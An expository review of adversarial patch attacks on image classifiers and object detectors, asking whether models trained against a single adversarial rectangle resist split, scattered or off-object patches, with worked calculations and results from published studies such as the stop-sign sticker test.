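# Multiple, Scattered and Off-Object Patches Against Models Trained on Single Patches

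## Adversarial patches and training against them

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has chosen so that a computer-vision model gives a wrong output for the whole image. In the older kind of adversarial example, the attacker changes every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, which is hard to do to a street scene. A patch can be printed and placed in the scene. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and the image-recognition network VGG16 labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. After they laid a printed patch on the table, the network labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

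Patch adversarial training defends a model by generating patches against it as it trains and giving it the patched images with the correct labels. In nearly all such work, each image carries one connected patch, usually a square or a rectangle. Attackers can instead split the same patch area into several pieces, or place a patch where none appeared during training.

### What the models do and how researchers score them

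A classifier takes in an image, returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. An attacker looks for pixel values that raise this loss.

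Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack, and robust error is 100% minus that share. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, count an image as an error if the network misclassifies it without a patch or if any of the attacker's attempts succeeds. The result depends heavily on the strength of the attack. For one of their patch-trained networks, robust error rose from 16.4% to 57.2% when the attack went from ten optimisation steps to a thousand, with the same patch size and three attempts per image. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it.

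An object detector has to find and label every object in a scene. It outputs a list of bounding boxes, upright rectangles drawn around objects, each with a class and a confidence score. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to grade this list. First, a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression removes the less confident of two boxes that overlap heavily. A remaining box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps a true box closely enough. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box of the right size that is shifted sideways from the true box by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5.

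Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Adding boxes from most to least confident gives a curve of precision against recall, and the area under that curve is the average precision for one class. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision, or mAP. mAP@50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and mAP@50:95 averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A patch can lower the score by making the detector miss an object, by displacing a box or by producing boxes where there is no object.

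### The patched image

Let x be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let m be a mask, a grid of the same size that holds 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else, and let d be the patch's content. The patched image is then

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d

with the products taken pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel survives, and where m is 1 the patch replaces it outright. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, set up their attack in this way, and Rao and colleagues took over the formula.

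The mask m specifies the layout of the patches in an image, meaning their number, size, shape and positions, but not their appearance. The patch budget is the share of ones in m, which is the total fraction of the image that the attacker may change across all patches. The formula does not require the ones to form a single block.

To find a good d, attackers usually assume white-box access, meaning they know the network's weights and can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves each patch pixel a small step in that direction and clips any value that leaves the permitted range. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights. Brown and colleagues simulated this by optimising a patch against four networks and testing it on a fifth. Researchers normally test defences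 with white-box attacks, because a patch made without the weights may fail for lack of information and make the defence look stronger than it is.

Patches also differ in how many images one d has to serve. An image-specific patch has a single target picture, while a universal patch has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen. Karmon and colleagues made both kinds against an undefended network, Inception v3, with a square of 42 × 42 pixels on images of 299 × 299, about 2% of the area. Their image-specific patches were brittle: shifting one by a single pixel restored the original prediction with high confidence. They then drew a new image and a new position at random at every optimisation step. The patches that came out of this procedure drove the network off the original class at 97% of the positions they tried on unseen images. (Both results come from a setting in which patch pixels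 could take values outside the range of a real image. With legal values a universal patch still changed the prediction in 78.9% of attempts.)

The one-pixel result shows that a patch optimised for one position may fail at the next, but it does not show whether the attacker could have optimised another patch for the new position. The result of any test of a defence on unfamiliar positions can therefore depend on whether the experimenter moves an old patch or optimises a new one.

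### Training against the worst patch

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form it still has. The defender first names a set S of changes that the attacker may make, and then looks for weights that keep the loss low under the worst change in S. For patches, with f the network, w its weights, y the correct label and L the loss, this becomes

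minimise over w: the average over images of [ max over (m, d) in S of L( f( (1 − m) · x + m · d ; w ), y ) ]

The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and the defender solves the minimisation outside. In practice, training alternates between the two by attacking the current network on a batch of images, updating the weights on the attacked images, and repeating with the next batch.

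If the average in this expression is close to zero, no attack in S fools the network on the images concerned, provided the search has found the maximum. Mądry and colleagues had evidence that PGD comes close to the maximum for small changes spread over the whole image, since 100,000 random starting points led to almost the same loss. Their evidence does not cover patches, where the attacker also chooses the mask m. The mask's position is discrete, so gradient steps cannot move it. The two recipes below differ mainly in how they search for a position.

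### A grey rectangle first, then its pixels

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained face-recognition networks against faint changes to the whole image, then attacked them with adversarial eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the pixels. Accuracy fell below 40% under strong attacks. They therefore redefined S, the set of allowed perturbations, so that the attacker places one rectangle of fixed dimensions anywhere in the image and fills it with nearly unrestricted noise.

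Running PGD at every possible position would take too much computation, so they first slide a plain mid-grey rectangle over the image and keep the position where the loss is highest. Then they run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle at that position. For face images of 224 × 224 pixels they used rectangles of 100 × 50 or 70 × 70, roughly 10% of the image. For traffic signs of 32 × 32 pixels they used 10 × 5 or 7 × 7, roughly 5%. In the main experiments PGD ran for 30 or 50 steps. In the face experiments the noise could change a pixel by up to 127.5 on the 0–255 scale, enough to reach any valid value from mid-grey.

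The grey search is slow, even though it moves in strides of five pixels on faces and two on signs. As written, Wu and colleagues' algorithm tries 44 × 44 positions on a face image, which takes close to 2,000 passes through the network. Their faster variant computes the gradient of the loss once for the unpatched image, sums the squared gradient values inside each candidate rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the positions with the largest sums, 30 for faces and 10 for signs. Standard adversarial training follows either search. Wu and colleagues start from a network already trained on ordinary images and train it for five more passes over the data.

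This shortcut finds the place where covering part of the image does the most damage, but optimised pixels might do more damage elsewhere. On faces, the rectangles tended to cover the eyes and upper lip, which Wu and colleagues note also makes the face harder for people to recognise. The trained networks also resisted attacks of other shapes, including a set of small stickers on stop signs. This is the main reason to expect the training to help against anything other than single rectangles.

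### A patch that moves while it learns

Rao and colleagues optimise position and content together. Their images, from the CIFAR10 collection of everyday objects and a German traffic-sign set, measure 32 × 32 pixels, and the patch is an 8 × 8 square, a budget of 6.25%. For each training image the attack runs as follows:

1. Put an 8 × 8 square of random pixels at a random position, clear of the central 10 × 10 region.
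2. Compute the gradient, move every patch pixel one step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip to the legal range.
3. Shift the patch by two pixels up, down, left and right in turn and compute the loss each time. If any shift raises the loss, adopt the best one, unless it would bring the patch into the central region.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until 25 rounds are complete, and keep the version with the highest loss.

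The central region stays free so that the patch cannot cover the object, which would leave no correct label. Without this rule the networks lost a good deal of accuracy. The rule also narrows S, because only 336 of the 625 positions that an 8 × 8 square can take in such an image avoid the centre. A faster version of step 3 tries one random direction instead of all four, which requires twice as many forward passes as a stationary patch rather than five times as many. Rao and colleagues also trained networks on patches that stay where they start, either at a random position or always near the top-left corner. Comparing these networks gives the best evidence of what happens at positions missing from training.

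Half of every training batch is clean images, so training minimises the worst-case loss on patched images plus the ordinary loss on clean ones. The patches are image-specific and untargeted, meaning that they succeed if the network predicts any wrong class. Rao and colleagues chose image-specific patches because they are stronger than universal ones, and found that networks trained on them also resist universal patches. They trained a small network (ResNet-20) from scratch for 200 passes over the data.

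### The question for other layouts

Both recipes produce a rectangle-trained model, meaning a network trained against one adversarial rectangle per image. There is less work on detectors. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same objective with a detector's loss in place of L. Li, Zhu and colleagues pointed out that the classifier recipes need more computation when applied to detectors. Wu and colleagues and Rao and colleagues search for one best position, since a classification image typically shows one object. A street scene has many objects, each of which may carry a patch, and the computation needed for the search grows with their number. Li, Zhu and colleagues therefore draw a random position inside each object's bounding box during training, so every training patch is centred on an object or close to it.

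Let S₁ be the set of masks that the training covers, each a single rectangle of a given size at any permitted position. The worst case over S₁ also includes any group of small patches that fits inside one permitted rectangle, because an attacker could produce the same image with the full rectangle by copying the original pixels into the gaps. This argument fails once the patches lie further apart than the rectangle's width or height, and the training objective then sets no limit on the loss. Wu and colleagues ask in their conclusion whether other types of occlusion would be more effective.

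Let S₂ be a set of masks that have the same patch budget but are not in S₁. These masks might split the budget among several separate patches, including scattered patches, whose pieces the attacker spreads over the image and optimises together. They might also place a single patch at a position not used in training or, for a detector, use off-object patches, which do not overlap the bounding box of the object they are meant to affect. If the weights make the maximum loss over S₁ small, how large is the maximum loss over S₂?

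## How splitting a patch budget changes the attack

An attacker who may split a patch budget has more layouts to choose from, so in principle the strongest possible attack cannot get weaker. In practice, the extra layouts make the search harder, and small patches may be too weak to matter. Undefended networks are the simplest place to measure whether splitting helps, because they have not been trained to resist any particular layout.

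### Three nested sets of attacks

Take an image of 32 × 32 pixels and a patch budget of 64 pixels, the 6.25% that Rao and colleagues used in training. Three sets of masks fit that budget:

- M₁ holds every mask made of one 8 × 8 square.
- M₄ holds every mask made of four 4 × 4 squares, which may touch or overlap.
- M_any holds every mask of at most 64 pixels, in any arrangement.

Four 4 × 4 squares pushed together in a two-by-two block form one 8 × 8 square, so every mask in M₁ also belongs to M₄. Four such squares never cover more than 64 pixels, so every mask in M₄ also belongs to M_any. For a fixed network and image, the highest loss that an attacker can reach therefore obeys

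max over M₁ ≤ max over M₄ ≤ max over M_any

An optimal attacker who can split the patch budget never does worse than one who cannot, since he can always keep the pieces together. This does not show how much he gains, if anything. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020), which proposes a defence built for a single patch, points out that patches lying far apart come close to an attack limited only by the number of pixels changed.

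M₄ includes M₁ only under three conditions, which experiments often break. First, the pieces must be allowed to touch. If the rules require a gap between stickers, no mask in M₄ forms the full square, and even an optimal attacker can do worse by splitting the patch. Second, the pieces must fit together into the original shape. Four equal squares can form a larger square, but two cannot. Third, each piece must be able to have different content, because four copies of the same small picture cannot reproduce an arbitrary 8 × 8 patch.

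### How many layouts there are to search

A square of side p can take (32 − p + 1)² positions in this image. One 8 × 8 patch has 25² = 625 positions. A 4 × 4 patch has 29² = 841, and there are about 2.1 × 10¹⁰ ways to choose four different positions from these, including overlapping placements. The number of ways to choose 64 separate pixels out of 1,024 has 103 digits.

About 3.1 million of these four-patch layouts, or 0.015%, fit inside a single 8 × 8 square. Training against one 8 × 8 square at any position covers only those layouts, though most of the others may be harmless.

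An attacker can easily test 625 positions on one image, but not 2.1 × 10¹⁰, even before optimising any pixels. For comparison, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) describes a test that pasted ten ready-made patches at every second position, one at a time and at three sizes, on 50,000 images. It took more than 10⁸ passes through the network.

A real attacker has to take shortcuts. He could place the four patches one at a time, choosing the best position for each given the earlier ones. This takes 4 × 841 = 3,364 trials but may miss a combination that works only as a whole. Extending the four-direction search of Rao and colleagues would take 16 trials a round if he moved the patches one at a time, and 256 if he tried every combination of directions. The best attack in M₄ is at least as strong as the best in M₁, but a search that covers a tiny part of M₄ can return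 a weaker attack than a thorough search of M₁.

Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) observed this effect with very small budgets in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*. They changed 4, 9 or 16 pixels of an image, either anywhere or in one contiguous shape such as a square. They attacked six undefended models, of which two were ordinary classifiers (ResNet-50 and VAN-base) and four match images to text captions (CLIP, AltCLIP, GroupViT and ALIGN). Using only the models' output probabilities, they kept 300 candidate perturbations and improved them over 100 rounds of evolutionary search, on 100 images per model.

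Scattered pixels were more effective than a square patch with the same number of pixels on most models. When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong label on CLIP, 16 scattered pixels succeeded on 68% of images and a 4 × 4 square on 50%. On ALIGN the square did better, with a success rate of 71% against 64% when each attack used nine pixels. On AltCLIP scattered pixels did better with four and nine pixels, but the square did slightly better with 16.

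A 4 × 4 square is one way of choosing 16 pixels, so the best scattered attack on any image must be at least as good as the best square. The square therefore does better on ALIGN and AltCLIP only because the search doesn't find the best scattered pixels. For 16 scattered pixels, the search has to choose 80 numbers, since each pixel has two coordinates and three colour values. A 4 × 4 square has only 50, one pair of coordinates and 48 colour values, and its pixels are adjacent from the start.

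### What separate patches can reach

Splitting a patch might strengthen an attack partly because separate patches can influence more of the network. In a convolutional network, each internal feature depends on a limited window of the image, its receptive field. Xiang and colleagues give (p + r − 1)/s, rounded up, as the maximum number of windows a patch can touch along each axis, where p is the side of the patch, r is the side of the receptive field, and s is the distance in pixels between neighbouring windows.

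A 32 × 32 image has 24 × 24 = 576 windows of 9 × 9 pixels if they are placed at every position (s = 1). One 8 × 8 patch touches at most 8 + 9 − 1 = 16 window positions along each axis, or 256 windows (44% of the total).

An attacker can instead split the patch into four 4 × 4 squares, with their top-left corners at rows 8 and 20 and columns 8 and 20, counting from 0. Each square touches 4 + 9 − 1 = 12 window positions along each axis. The squares that start at row 8 touch the windows starting at rows 0 to 11, and those that start at row 20 touch the windows starting at rows 12 to 23. The same holds for columns, so together the four squares touch all 576 windows.

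However, a patch that touches a window does not necessarily control its output. Xiang and colleagues note that a feature depends exponentially more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges. The attacker controls the central pixel of 64 windows in both layouts, provided the large patch lies away from the image border. On average, the attacker controls about 20 of the 81 pixels in each touched window with the single patch, but only 9 with the four small ones. Splitting spreads the same pixels more thinly over more windows, and whether this helps depends on how a window responds to a few changed pixels.

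Many networks also have receptive fields so large that a single patch already reaches nearly all their features. ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 × 483 pixels, larger than its usual 224 × 224 input images. Xiang and colleagues attacked this network with one patch covering 3% of the pixels of photographs from the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. The share of internal features that individually pointed to a wrong class rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the final prediction was wrong on 99.9% of images. The patch also produced extremely large values in favour of the wrong class, which dominate when a network simply averages its features. A single patch can therefore be enough against such a network, and the wider reach of several patches is less useful.

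How widely the changed pixels are spread may matter more in vision transformers, which cut the image into tiles and process each tile as a unit. The version of CLIP that Botocan and colleagues tested uses tiles of 32 × 32 pixels, so an image of 224 × 224 has 49. Sixteen scattered pixels can fall in 16 different tiles, while a 4 × 4 square can touch four at most. Botocan and colleagues suggest that this is why scattered pixels did better on most transformers. They also suggest that filter size explains why the square attack on ALIGN, a convolutional model with 3 × 3 filters, improved most when the square grew from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3. Both explanations are conjectures that they did not test separately.

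### When small patches do more damage per pixel

The balance also depends on the attack's strength. A classifier gives each class a score before it converts the scores to probabilities, and the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. An attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero.

Suppose an image has a margin of 10 and the best single patch lowers it by 8, so the attack fails. The attacker then splits the patch into four pieces, each with a quarter of the area. If a patch's effect grows with the square root of its area, each piece lowers the margin by 8/2 = 4, the four together lower it by 16, and the attack succeeds. If the effect grows with the square of the area, each piece lowers the margin by 8/16 = 0.5, and the four together lower it by only 2, compared with 8 for the single patch.

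More generally, let the effect of a patch of area a be c · aᵝ for some constants c and β. Then k equal pieces with total area A have a combined effect of

k · c · (A/k)ᵝ = k^(1−β) · c · Aᵝ

which is the effect of the single patch multiplied by k^(1−β). Splitting pays when β is below 1, meaning that small patches do more damage per pixel than large ones. At β = 1 it changes nothing. In the example, four pieces need a factor of at least 1.25 to turn 8 into 10, which requires β to be below about 0.84.

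A patch's real effect need not follow a single power of its area. A very small patch may do almost nothing, and enlarging a very large one may add little. In that case, the attacker does best with pieces of the size that does the most damage per pixel, so splitting a large patch into a few pieces could help, while splitting it into dozens could ruin the attack.

This calculation assumes that the pieces' effects add up and that every piece has an equally good position. Two patches that change the same features may achieve less together than the sum of their separate effects, but an attacker who optimises them together may find combinations that achieve more. Differences in position can also make splitting more or less effective. A single large patch has to cover whatever surrounds the best spot, while small patches can each take a different good spot if the image has several.

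### How damage falls as a patch shrinks

Several experiments measure how a single patch weakens as it shrinks. They provide only indirect evidence about β because they count successful attacks and do not record margins.

*Minority Reports Defense* (2020) tried every position of a patch on images of handwritten digits, optimising the patch separately at each one. Patches of 4 × 4, 6 × 6 and 8 × 8 pixels succeeded on 19%, 45% and 80% of images, or about 1.2 percentage points per pixel at each size. The success rate depends on how the margins vary from image to image, so it may not track a patch's effect on the margin. If it did, this proportionality would imply that splitting a patch gains or loses little. Among the images that a 6 × 6 patch could attack, it worked at 41 positions on average.

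Attack success levels off as a single patch grows. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) tested patches of different sizes against an object detector on eight images. Patches smaller than 60 × 60 pixels succeeded at most 50% of the time, a 100 × 100 patch (5.78% of the image) exceeded 90%, and larger ones added little. Rao and colleagues found that error on their normally trained CIFAR10 network levelled off at about 8 × 8. On traffic signs it fell slightly at 11 × 11, which they attribute to a large patch having fewer possible positions. A plateau suggests that an attacker with area to spare should consider a second patch, although success rates flatten near 100% even if the damage to the margin keeps growing.

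Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, removed parts of patches that hide faces from a detector. Without a patch, the detector found 73.4% of the faces in the easiest part of their test set at a strict confidence threshold. One of their universal patches reduced this to 2.7%. When they removed half of that patch, the detector found 30.6% to 47.4% of the faces, depending on which half they removed. On average, the remaining half kept a little under half of the effect.

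Shrinking a patch weakened the attack more than cutting it did. With another of Yang and colleagues' patches, the detector found 20.6% of the faces when the patch was full size, 46.7% when they reduced it to 80%, and 62.5% at 60%, where about a fifth of the original effect remained. The effect fell faster than the patch's area even if 60% means side length rather than area, which would leave 36% of the original area. This puts β above 1, which counts against splitting. However, the patch had been optimised for full size, and one made for the smaller size might have kept more of its strength. Yang and colleagues did not test several small patches together.

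### Attacks with one, two and four patches

Researchers have used split budgets on physical objects. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) fooled a traffic-sign classifier by putting several small stickers on a stop sign. Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, mounted flat screens showing patches on a parked car and filmed it from a moving camera. The detector YOLOv2 failed to recognise the car as a car in 43.4% of video frames with one screen on the back, and in 74% with a second screen on the left side. Those figures are for the most effective of three ways of optimising the patches. With the other two, the second screen raised the failure rate from 37% to 62.4% and from 24.8% to 28.5%.

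The second screen added patch area and covered a side of the car that the first did not face, so the improvement does not isolate the effect of splitting a fixed budget. It does show that several patches can stay in view over a wider range of camera angles than a single flat patch on a car can.

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) comes closer to a test at fixed area. The paper is mainly about a tool that flags patched images, but it also reports how often attacks with different numbers of patches succeeded against undefended models. The classifier was ResNet-50, tested on ImageNet and CIFAR10. One attack optimised the patch pixels separately for each image, starting with a 32 × 32 square at a random position and adding more squares at mirrored positions. Another pasted in a ready-made universal patch, resized when there were several copies. The object detector was YOLOv2, attacked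 with two ready-made patches, one made to suppress detections and one made to look natural, on photographs of pedestrians (INRIA) and everyday objects (Pascal VOC).

| Model and attack in the tests by Byrd Victorica and colleagues | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, optimised for each image | 89.6% | 94.3% | 98.5% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR10, optimised for each image | 50.2% | 68.8% | 79.2% |
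| ResNet-50, ImageNet, universal patch | 21.5% | 33.5% | 29.2% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR10, universal patch | 8.8% | 14.6% | 16.7% |
| YOLOv2, pedestrians, suppressing patch | 80.9% | 51.4% | not tested |
| YOLOv2, everyday objects, suppressing patch | 73.6% | 59.1% | not tested |
| YOLOv2, pedestrians, natural-looking patch | 22.9% | 21.5% | not tested |
| YOLOv2, everyday objects, natural-looking patch | 28.5% | 26.0% | not tested |

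The classifier attacks with optimised pixels became steadily stronger as the budget was split among more patches. On CIFAR10, four patches succeeded on 79.2% of images, compared with 50.2% for one patch, even though the attacker chose the positions at random. The universal patch on ImageNet worked best as two copies and somewhat less well as four. This is consistent with there being a best piece size, but resizing alone could also explain it.

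It is unclear how much of the classifier gain comes from splitting. *SpaNN* states in an appendix that the attacked area stays the same whatever the number of patches, but elsewhere describes the method as adding new regions to the 32 × 32 square. If each added region was as large as the original, four patches covered four times the area, and the comparison changed both the budget and the layout.

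The detector tests compared one patch covering 20% of the object's bounding box, placed in its centre, with two patches covering 10% each, placed diagonally across the centre from each other. Splitting weakened the attack in all four comparisons, most of all for the patch that had been strongest. Byrd Victorica and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that they shrank the single patch and pasted it twice, without optimising anything for the new layout. Each copy had 71% of the original side length and was no longer in the position the patch was made for. The guarantee that an optimal attacker never loses by splitting did not apply, because the two copies had the same content and could not join into the original square.

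## The case for training on a single rectangle

Wu and colleagues trained their networks against one rectangle per image but wanted them to withstand attacks of other shapes, such as eyeglass frames and sets of stickers. At its strongest, the argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. Physical attacks have something in common: the attacker covers a limited part of the scene with adversarial content, because a larger change would look suspicious.
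2. The training attack finds a rectangle close to the worst one for each image.
3. A network trained against such rectangles learns to resist covered areas in general, whatever their shape.
4. That resistance holds when the attacker covers several areas at once.

Wu and colleagues argue explicitly for the claim about limited areas. They support the rest mostly by experiment, and only their test with stickers on stop signs is relevant to several patches.

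### Attacks that cover a limited area

Networks trained against faint changes to the whole image had done badly against eyeglass frames and stickers. Wu and colleagues found that the training had worked against faint changes but had prepared the networks for the wrong attack. On faces, a network trained on changes of up to 16 levels per pixel (on the 0–255 scale) classified 83.8% of images correctly under changes of up to 4 levels, compared with 1.7% for an undefended network. Wu and colleagues therefore looked for a better description of physical attacks and settled on occlusion, in which adversarial content hides part of the scene. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion has to keep that content small but can choose its shape and position.

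Some physical attacks do not fit this description. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) introduced the sticker attack on stop signs, but they also printed a stop sign poster with subtle changes across its whole face. A road-sign classifier labeled the poster a speed limit sign at all 15 combinations of distance and angle. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker that goes on the camera instead of the object. In *PBCAT*, Li and colleagues call patches the simplest kind of physical attack and also consider adversarial textures that cover most of an object's surface.

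Wu and colleagues leave out posters because these would look highly suspicious, so their claim is partly a decision about which attacks to defend against. Their training helps little against other attacks. When the attacker could change every pixel of a face image by up to 4 levels, their rectangle-trained networks classified between 0.4% and 3.4% of images correctly, about the same as the undefended network.

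A limited area also need not be connected. Wu and colleagues justify the rectangle by saying that physical attacks tend to be contiguous, yet the sticker attack they set out to stop uses several separate pieces.

### How close the training attack comes to the worst rectangle

In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, Li and Ji (2021) object to choosing the position with a grey rectangle before optimising the pixels. They trained a second network, a generator, that takes an image and outputs a patch and its position together.

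On undefended face networks, with square patches covering 2% of the image, the generator's attack succeeded on 76.4% of images and the exhaustive grey search on 64.5%, so the grey search missed an existing attack on at least 11.9% of images. The gap shrinks as patches grow. With patches covering 5% of the image, the generator succeeded on 88.4% and the grey search on 86.0%. At 10%, about the size that Wu and colleagues used for faces, both succeeded on more than 99%. On traffic signs, with patches covering 5% of the image, the generator succeeded on 91.3% and the grey search on 89.4%.

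At the sizes used in training, the two-step search looks nearly as strong as the alternative. But these figures come from undefended networks, on which a large patch works in most places. After training, fewer weak spots remain, so a poor choice of position could matter more. Li and Ji's comparison of attacks does not measure this effect. Even a better search would only tighten the limit on the loss for single rectangles.

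### Other shapes and larger patches

There is fairly good evidence that the training also helps against single areas of other shapes. Li and Ji repeated the eyeglass attack on face networks with 300 optimisation steps. The undefended network classified no images correctly, and a network trained on faint changes classified 36.6% correctly. Networks trained on rectangles using the gradient search reached 81.9%, and those trained using the exhaustive search reached 85.9%. Wu and colleagues also tried a heart covering 8% of the face, a large triangle, and a mask combining triangles with a circle, and found that the training helped against all three.

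Training on a single rectangle also helps to some extent against larger patches. Wu and colleagues attacked their face networks with universal square patches at random positions. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained with exhaustive search on rectangles covering about 10% of the image.

| Accuracy on faces in the tests by Wu and colleagues | 10% patch | 15% patch | 20% patch | 25% patch |
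|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% |
| Trained on 100 × 50 rectangles | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% |
| Trained on 70 × 70 squares | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% |

Accuracy holds at one and a half times the training size and collapses at two and a half times. Plausibly, the networks learned to use evidence from all over the face, so hiding one part leaves enough visible. This would also help against several small patches, as long as together they don't spoil too much of the evidence. However, universal patches are weaker than patches optimised for each image, so accuracy might collapse at a smaller size under a stronger attack.

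### Why resistance to one patch does not compose

Let x ⊕ A be the image x with patch A pasted onto it, and let f be a classifier that resists single patches on x, meaning that f(x ⊕ A) is the correct class for every permitted patch A. An attacker with two patches produces x ⊕ A ⊕ B. To conclude that f also classifies this image correctly, we would need f to resist single patches on x ⊕ A. But the training objective takes the worst case only over single patches on x, so training never adds a second patch to x ⊕ A.

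A toy classifier shows how large the gap can be. Suppose it separately classifies three small regions of the image that are too far apart for one patch to touch two of them, then outputs the majority vote. If all three votes are correct, one patch can change at most one of them, so the classifier's error on this image under the training attack is zero. An attacker with two patches can change two votes and make the classifier output the wrong class.

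Two classifiers can have the same training loss on single patches but differ in how well they withstand a second patch. Suppose each chooses between two classes, so the loss depends only on the margin. The first has a margin of 10 on the clean image, and the worst patch lowers it by 3. The second has a margin of 20, and the worst patch lowers it by 13. Both have a margin of 7 under the worst patch, and so a loss of about 0.0009. If a second patch lowers each margin by the same amount again, the first classifier keeps a margin of 4, while the second drops to −6 and misclassifies the image. Training can lower the single-patch loss by making patches less harmful or by raising the margin on clean images, but only the former helps against further patches.

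In these examples each extra patch is full size, so the attacker's budget doubles. An attacker could instead split the original budget between two half-size patches. The toy classifier would also fail against this attack if half a patch is enough to change a vote, but it would survive if that takes a full patch. Training on single rectangles covers the two halves together only when they are close to each other.

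The defender could try to cover scattered patches by training on a rectangle large enough to contain them all. Xiang and colleagues consider this for their own defence, which masks suspicious features inside the network, and note that the merged region can become too large when the patches lie far apart. The four scattered 4 × 4 squares from the earlier example cover 64 pixels, but the smallest rectangle around them measures 16 × 16, or 256 pixels. Filling that rectangle with arbitrary content would hide a quarter of the 32 × 32 image, which may leave too little visible for the network to recognise the object.

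So whether resistance carries over from one patch to several is a matter for experiment.

### The stop-sign test

Eykholt and colleagues designed their sticker attack against LISA-CNN, a small network that recognises US road signs. They noticed that the position of the stickers affected the attack, so they first looked for the sign's weak areas by letting the attack change the whole face of the sign, with a penalty on the total change that concentrated it where the network was most vulnerable. They then placed stickers on those areas and optimised again. In the laboratory, a set of black and white stickers made LISA-CNN classify a real stop sign as a speed limit sign from every position tested. In video filmed from a moving car, the stickers worked in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

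Wu and colleagues simulated this attack on digital images. They used the same kind of network and photographs of 16 types of sign from the LISA collection, resized to 32 × 32 pixels, with 3,509 for training and 1,148 for validation. They tested on 40 stop signs from the validation images. The attack used Eykholt and colleagues' mask, which Wu and colleagues describe as "a collection of small rectangles". It filled the mask with random noise and then optimised those pixels against each network. Any wrong class counted as a success.

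Neither paper states in its text how many stickers the mask contains or how much of the image they cover. The stickers' total area therefore can't be compared with the training rectangle, a 7 × 7 square covering 4.8% of the image, and the experiment is not a test at a fixed patch budget.

The table compares the rectangle-trained networks with the best conventional defences. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer.

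| Network in the tests by Wu and colleagues | All sign types, no attack | Stop signs, no attack | Stickers, 10 steps | Stickers, 100 steps | Stickers, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.7% | 100% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| Best adversarial training on faint changes | 97.0% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Best randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 100% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| Rectangle-trained, gradient search | 95.8% | 100% | 85% | 85.5% | 84% |
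| Rectangle-trained, exhaustive search | 92.5% | 100% | 92% | 92% | 90.5% |

Training on one rectangle clearly helped against several stickers at once. The rectangle-trained networks' accuracy also barely changed between 10 and 1,000 attack steps, so running the same attack for longer probably would not have broken them.

The 90.5% accuracy is the best result among 16 versions that Wu and colleagues trained with different rectangle shapes, search methods and numbers of optimisation steps. Under 1,000 steps of the sticker attack, the versions' accuracy ranged from 71% to 90.5%, with a median of about 81%. Even the worst beat the 62.5% of randomised smoothing, but the size of the improvement depends on the version. More optimisation steps in training did not reliably help. With exhaustive search and the square, accuracy was 85% for 7 steps, 79% for 20, 90.5% for 30 and 88.5% for 50.

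The test set is also small. If a network classifies 36 of 40 images correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar images runs from about 77% to 96%. Randomised smoothing classified 25 of 40 correctly, which gives an interval of 47% to 76%.

All 40 images also show the same stop sign, so a network that predicted "stop" too often would look robust in this test. The exhaustive search reduced accuracy across all sign types from 98.7% to 92.5%, but that drop alone does not show that the network overpredicts "stop".

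Li and Ji repeated the test with the same mask, again on 40 stop signs. Against a 1,000-step attack, their undefended network had 24.3% accuracy, while the networks trained on rectangles had 82.8% with the gradient search and 90.8% with the exhaustive search. This is good evidence that the result is reproducible, but it adds no new sign, image size or sticker layout.

A network trained on their generator's patches, again one 7 × 7 square per image, did better still, at 94.6%. This fits their claim that the two-step search is not the strongest training attack, but longer training may also explain some of the gain. They trained for 5,000 passes over the sign data, while Wu and colleagues' recipe uses five.

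### Stickers chosen for another network

The most serious limit of the stop-sign test is that the mask, which sets where the stickers go, was fixed. Eykholt and colleagues placed the stickers where an undefended network was weak. Wu and colleagues optimised the stickers' pixels against each defended network but did not move the stickers. Training on rectangles may have removed the weak areas or moved them elsewhere, and the test does not show which.

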